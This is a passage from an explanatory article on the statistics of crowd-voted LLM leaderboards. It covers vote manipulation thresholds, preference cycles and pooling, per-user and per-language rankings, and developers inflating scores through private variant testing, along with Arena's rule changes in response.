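The tiny percentages also make the problem look worse than it is, because most votes on the site don't involve the top two models. Reversing roughly 40 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins would erase its current 7-point lead. Those wins are less than 0.001% of all text votes, but about 1% of the votes involving Carbon.

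### Why a narrow interval doesn't rule this out

A confidence interval shows how much a score would vary if chance had produced a different set of votes. Random differences in the votes favor both sides and mostly cancel out, but someone who chooses which votes to delete can make every deletion push the score the same way.

Suppose X beats Y in 5,200 of 10,000 comparisons. The confidence interval for X's win rate runs from 51% to 53%, so its lead is statistically significant. Deleting 401 votes at random would typically change the win rate by about 0.1 percentage points, but deleting 401 of X's wins, or reversing 201 of them, would put Y ahead.

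If the win rate stays the same, collecting more votes narrows the interval but doesn't change the share of votes that must be reversed to change the winner. For two models, that share is the distance of the win rate from 50%. With a million comparisons and the same 52%, the interval shrinks to between 51.9% and 52.1%, but reversing just over 2% of the votes still changes the winner. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the second model had to end up far enough ahead that the two intervals didn't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but several datasets still failed the test.

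The right measure depends on what might be wrong with the votes. If voters make independent mistakes, the interval is the right guide, and in tests by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, random changes barely moved the ranking. The worst case matters when a small group of voters leans the same way. For example, X would win 52% of the time if 4% of voters always chose it and everyone else saw no difference. Several studies have shown that voters can deliberately manipulate such rankings.

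### What pooling hides

Very different groups of voters can produce the same win rate. If model X beats model Y 60% of the time, every voter may choose X in 60% of comparisons, or 60% of voters may always choose X while the other 40% always choose Y.

In the first case, X is a reasonable choice for everyone. In the second, it's the wrong choice for two people in five, and letting people pick their own model would suit everybody. You need a record of who cast each vote to tell the two cases apart.

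Pooling can also produce a cycle, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three groups of voters rank three models.

| Group | Share of voters | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Want correct code | 40% | A, B, C |
| Want short answers | 35% | B, C, A |
| Want a friendly tone | 25% | C, A, B |

A beats B by 65% to 35%, because the first and third groups prefer A. B beats C by 75% to 25%, but C beats A by 60% to 40%.

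A Bradley-Terry fit still puts the models in order. If each pair is compared equally often, B comes first with an average win rate of 55%, followed by A with 52.5% and C with 42.5%. The fit puts B about 12 points ahead of A and predicts that B will win 52% of comparisons between the two, but B actually wins 35%. If the site removed C, A would move into first place even though no voter had changed their mind.

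### Rankings by user and by language

Two studies from 2026 argue that Arena's overall ranking misrepresents most of its voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used a public set of votes by 13,383 users on 20 models to make a separate ranking for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. It measured how well each user's ranking correlated with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo scores but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, where 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

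Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. But much of the difference between users' rankings may be noise. The 115 users submitted 59 different prompts each on average, so each of the 20 models would appear in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. A score based on six comparisons has a margin of error of around ±280 points. Even if the users all had identical preferences, their measured rankings would differ widely.

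The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 supports the same conclusion, because both figures come from the same votes. With so few comparisons, many models will have won or lost every time, and a Bradley-Terry fit can't give those models a finite score. Elo moves each score only a little from its starting point, so it works better with so few votes. Gârbacea and colleagues instead think that Bradley-Terry captures individual tastes that Elo averages out.

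Some evidence suggests that the differences between people are real. In a test on 18 people, a program given only the topics and writing style of a person's prompts predicted that person's Elo scores with 35% less error than assuming that everyone has average preferences. For Bradley-Terry scores, the reduction was 12%. A split-half test on each person's votes would show more directly how much of the variation is stable.

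*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) uses about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages to make separate rankings for languages and language families. The five models that led overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok 4, one of the five, came last of the 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

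The paper also reports that most decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each one there is an opposite vote on the same pair of models. (It gives the share as 72% in one place and nearly two-thirds in another.) This shows that the models are close, but it doesn't show that voters are divided. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons with another, 80% of the votes cancel, whether the voters form two camps or all lean slightly the same way.

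The language rankings are better evidence. Their scores were much further apart than those in the overall ranking, and further apart than those from randomly chosen groups of votes. If voters within a language agree more with each other, the models' win rates will be further from 50% and their scores will spread out. But some of the groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, and scores from so little data spread out by chance. The comparison with random groups accounts for this only if those groups were equally small. Moondra and colleagues also tested how well each ranking predicted the same votes they had used to compute it, which favours rankings fitted to small groups.

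Still, language probably matters, since a model can write well in English and badly in Amharic. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank can depend on the voters' age, which also suggests real differences between groups.

### Several rankings or one

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single leaderboard with a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning response a high enough probability of winning. Their simplest method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until nearly all are covered. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. A portfolio of six models, built in a similar way, served twice as many votes as the top six models in the overall ranking.

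The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it. A very confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every decisive vote, since one of the two is always right, but neither would help anyone choose a model. A stronger test would be to assign each new voter to a ranking in advance, for instance by language, and check whether that ranking predicts the person's votes better than the overall ranking does.

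Gârbacea and colleagues similarly suggest separate rankings for types of user, with one for people who ask technical questions in formal language and another for people who chat casually about creative topics. Arena already publishes rankings by task and occupation.

The main advantage of a single ranking over a portfolio is precision. If a language accounts for 2% of votes, a model with 4,255 votes has about 85 in that language, and its margin of error grows from ±10 points to about ±74, which is too wide to distinguish the leading models.

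An overall ranking is also harder to exploit, because with dozens of rankings, many developers can find one that their model tops and advertise that. Some decisions also require an average. A company choosing one assistant for all its staff needs to know which model does best across everyone, even if no employee has exactly average tastes. The correlation of 0.43 suggests that the overall order is informative for individuals too, because noise in the personal rankings would lower that figure.

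Publishing a few other rankings alongside the overall one keeps most of these advantages, if the site defines the groups beforehand and each group has enough votes.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can also affect a ranking by choosing which models to enter. Arena lets them test unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately. If a developer submits ten equally good variants, chance will put some of the scores too high and others too low. If the developer then releases the variant with the highest score, that score is probably too high.

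The size of this effect depends on how many variants there are and how many votes each one receives. The table shows the average inflation in points when all variants are equally good.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

In the November ranking, an extra 14 points would lift the tenth model to third place.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published by Singh and colleagues in April 2025, brought private testing of models to wide attention. They counted 27 variants that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4, and argued that the practice favoured a few large companies and inflated their scores.

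Arena disputed much of this. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected to the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, saying the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and noted that the inflation fades as new votes come in after release.

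Arena's estimate is more realistic for variants of equal quality, but another of its replies supports the critics. They had submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, around 20 points or more, easily explain the difference. A developer who publishes only the better score benefits from this kind of luck.

How fast the inflation fades depends on the number of new votes. If the old votes stay in the calculation, 14 points of inflation from 3,000 votes falls to about 9 after 2,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000.

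Private testing also shows the developer which variant voters like best, since the variants usually differ, and new votes don't remove this effect. Arena argues that this benefits everyone because it helps companies find their best models. That holds if voters prefer the variant because it is more useful, but they may prefer it because it writes longer and more confident answers. In that case, the developer has found the variant that suits Arena's voters, and its high score will last.

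Arena has since tightened its rules. In its 2025 reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously before release, it has labeled the score "preliminary" until there are enough new votes. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the developer of a model that joins the ranking shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the one tested. Arena removes the model if the public version is different.

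Developers may still test several variants and keep the results private. The policy doesn't require them to publish how many they tried, so a reader who sees a new model at the top can't tell whether it was the only variant tested or the best of fifty.
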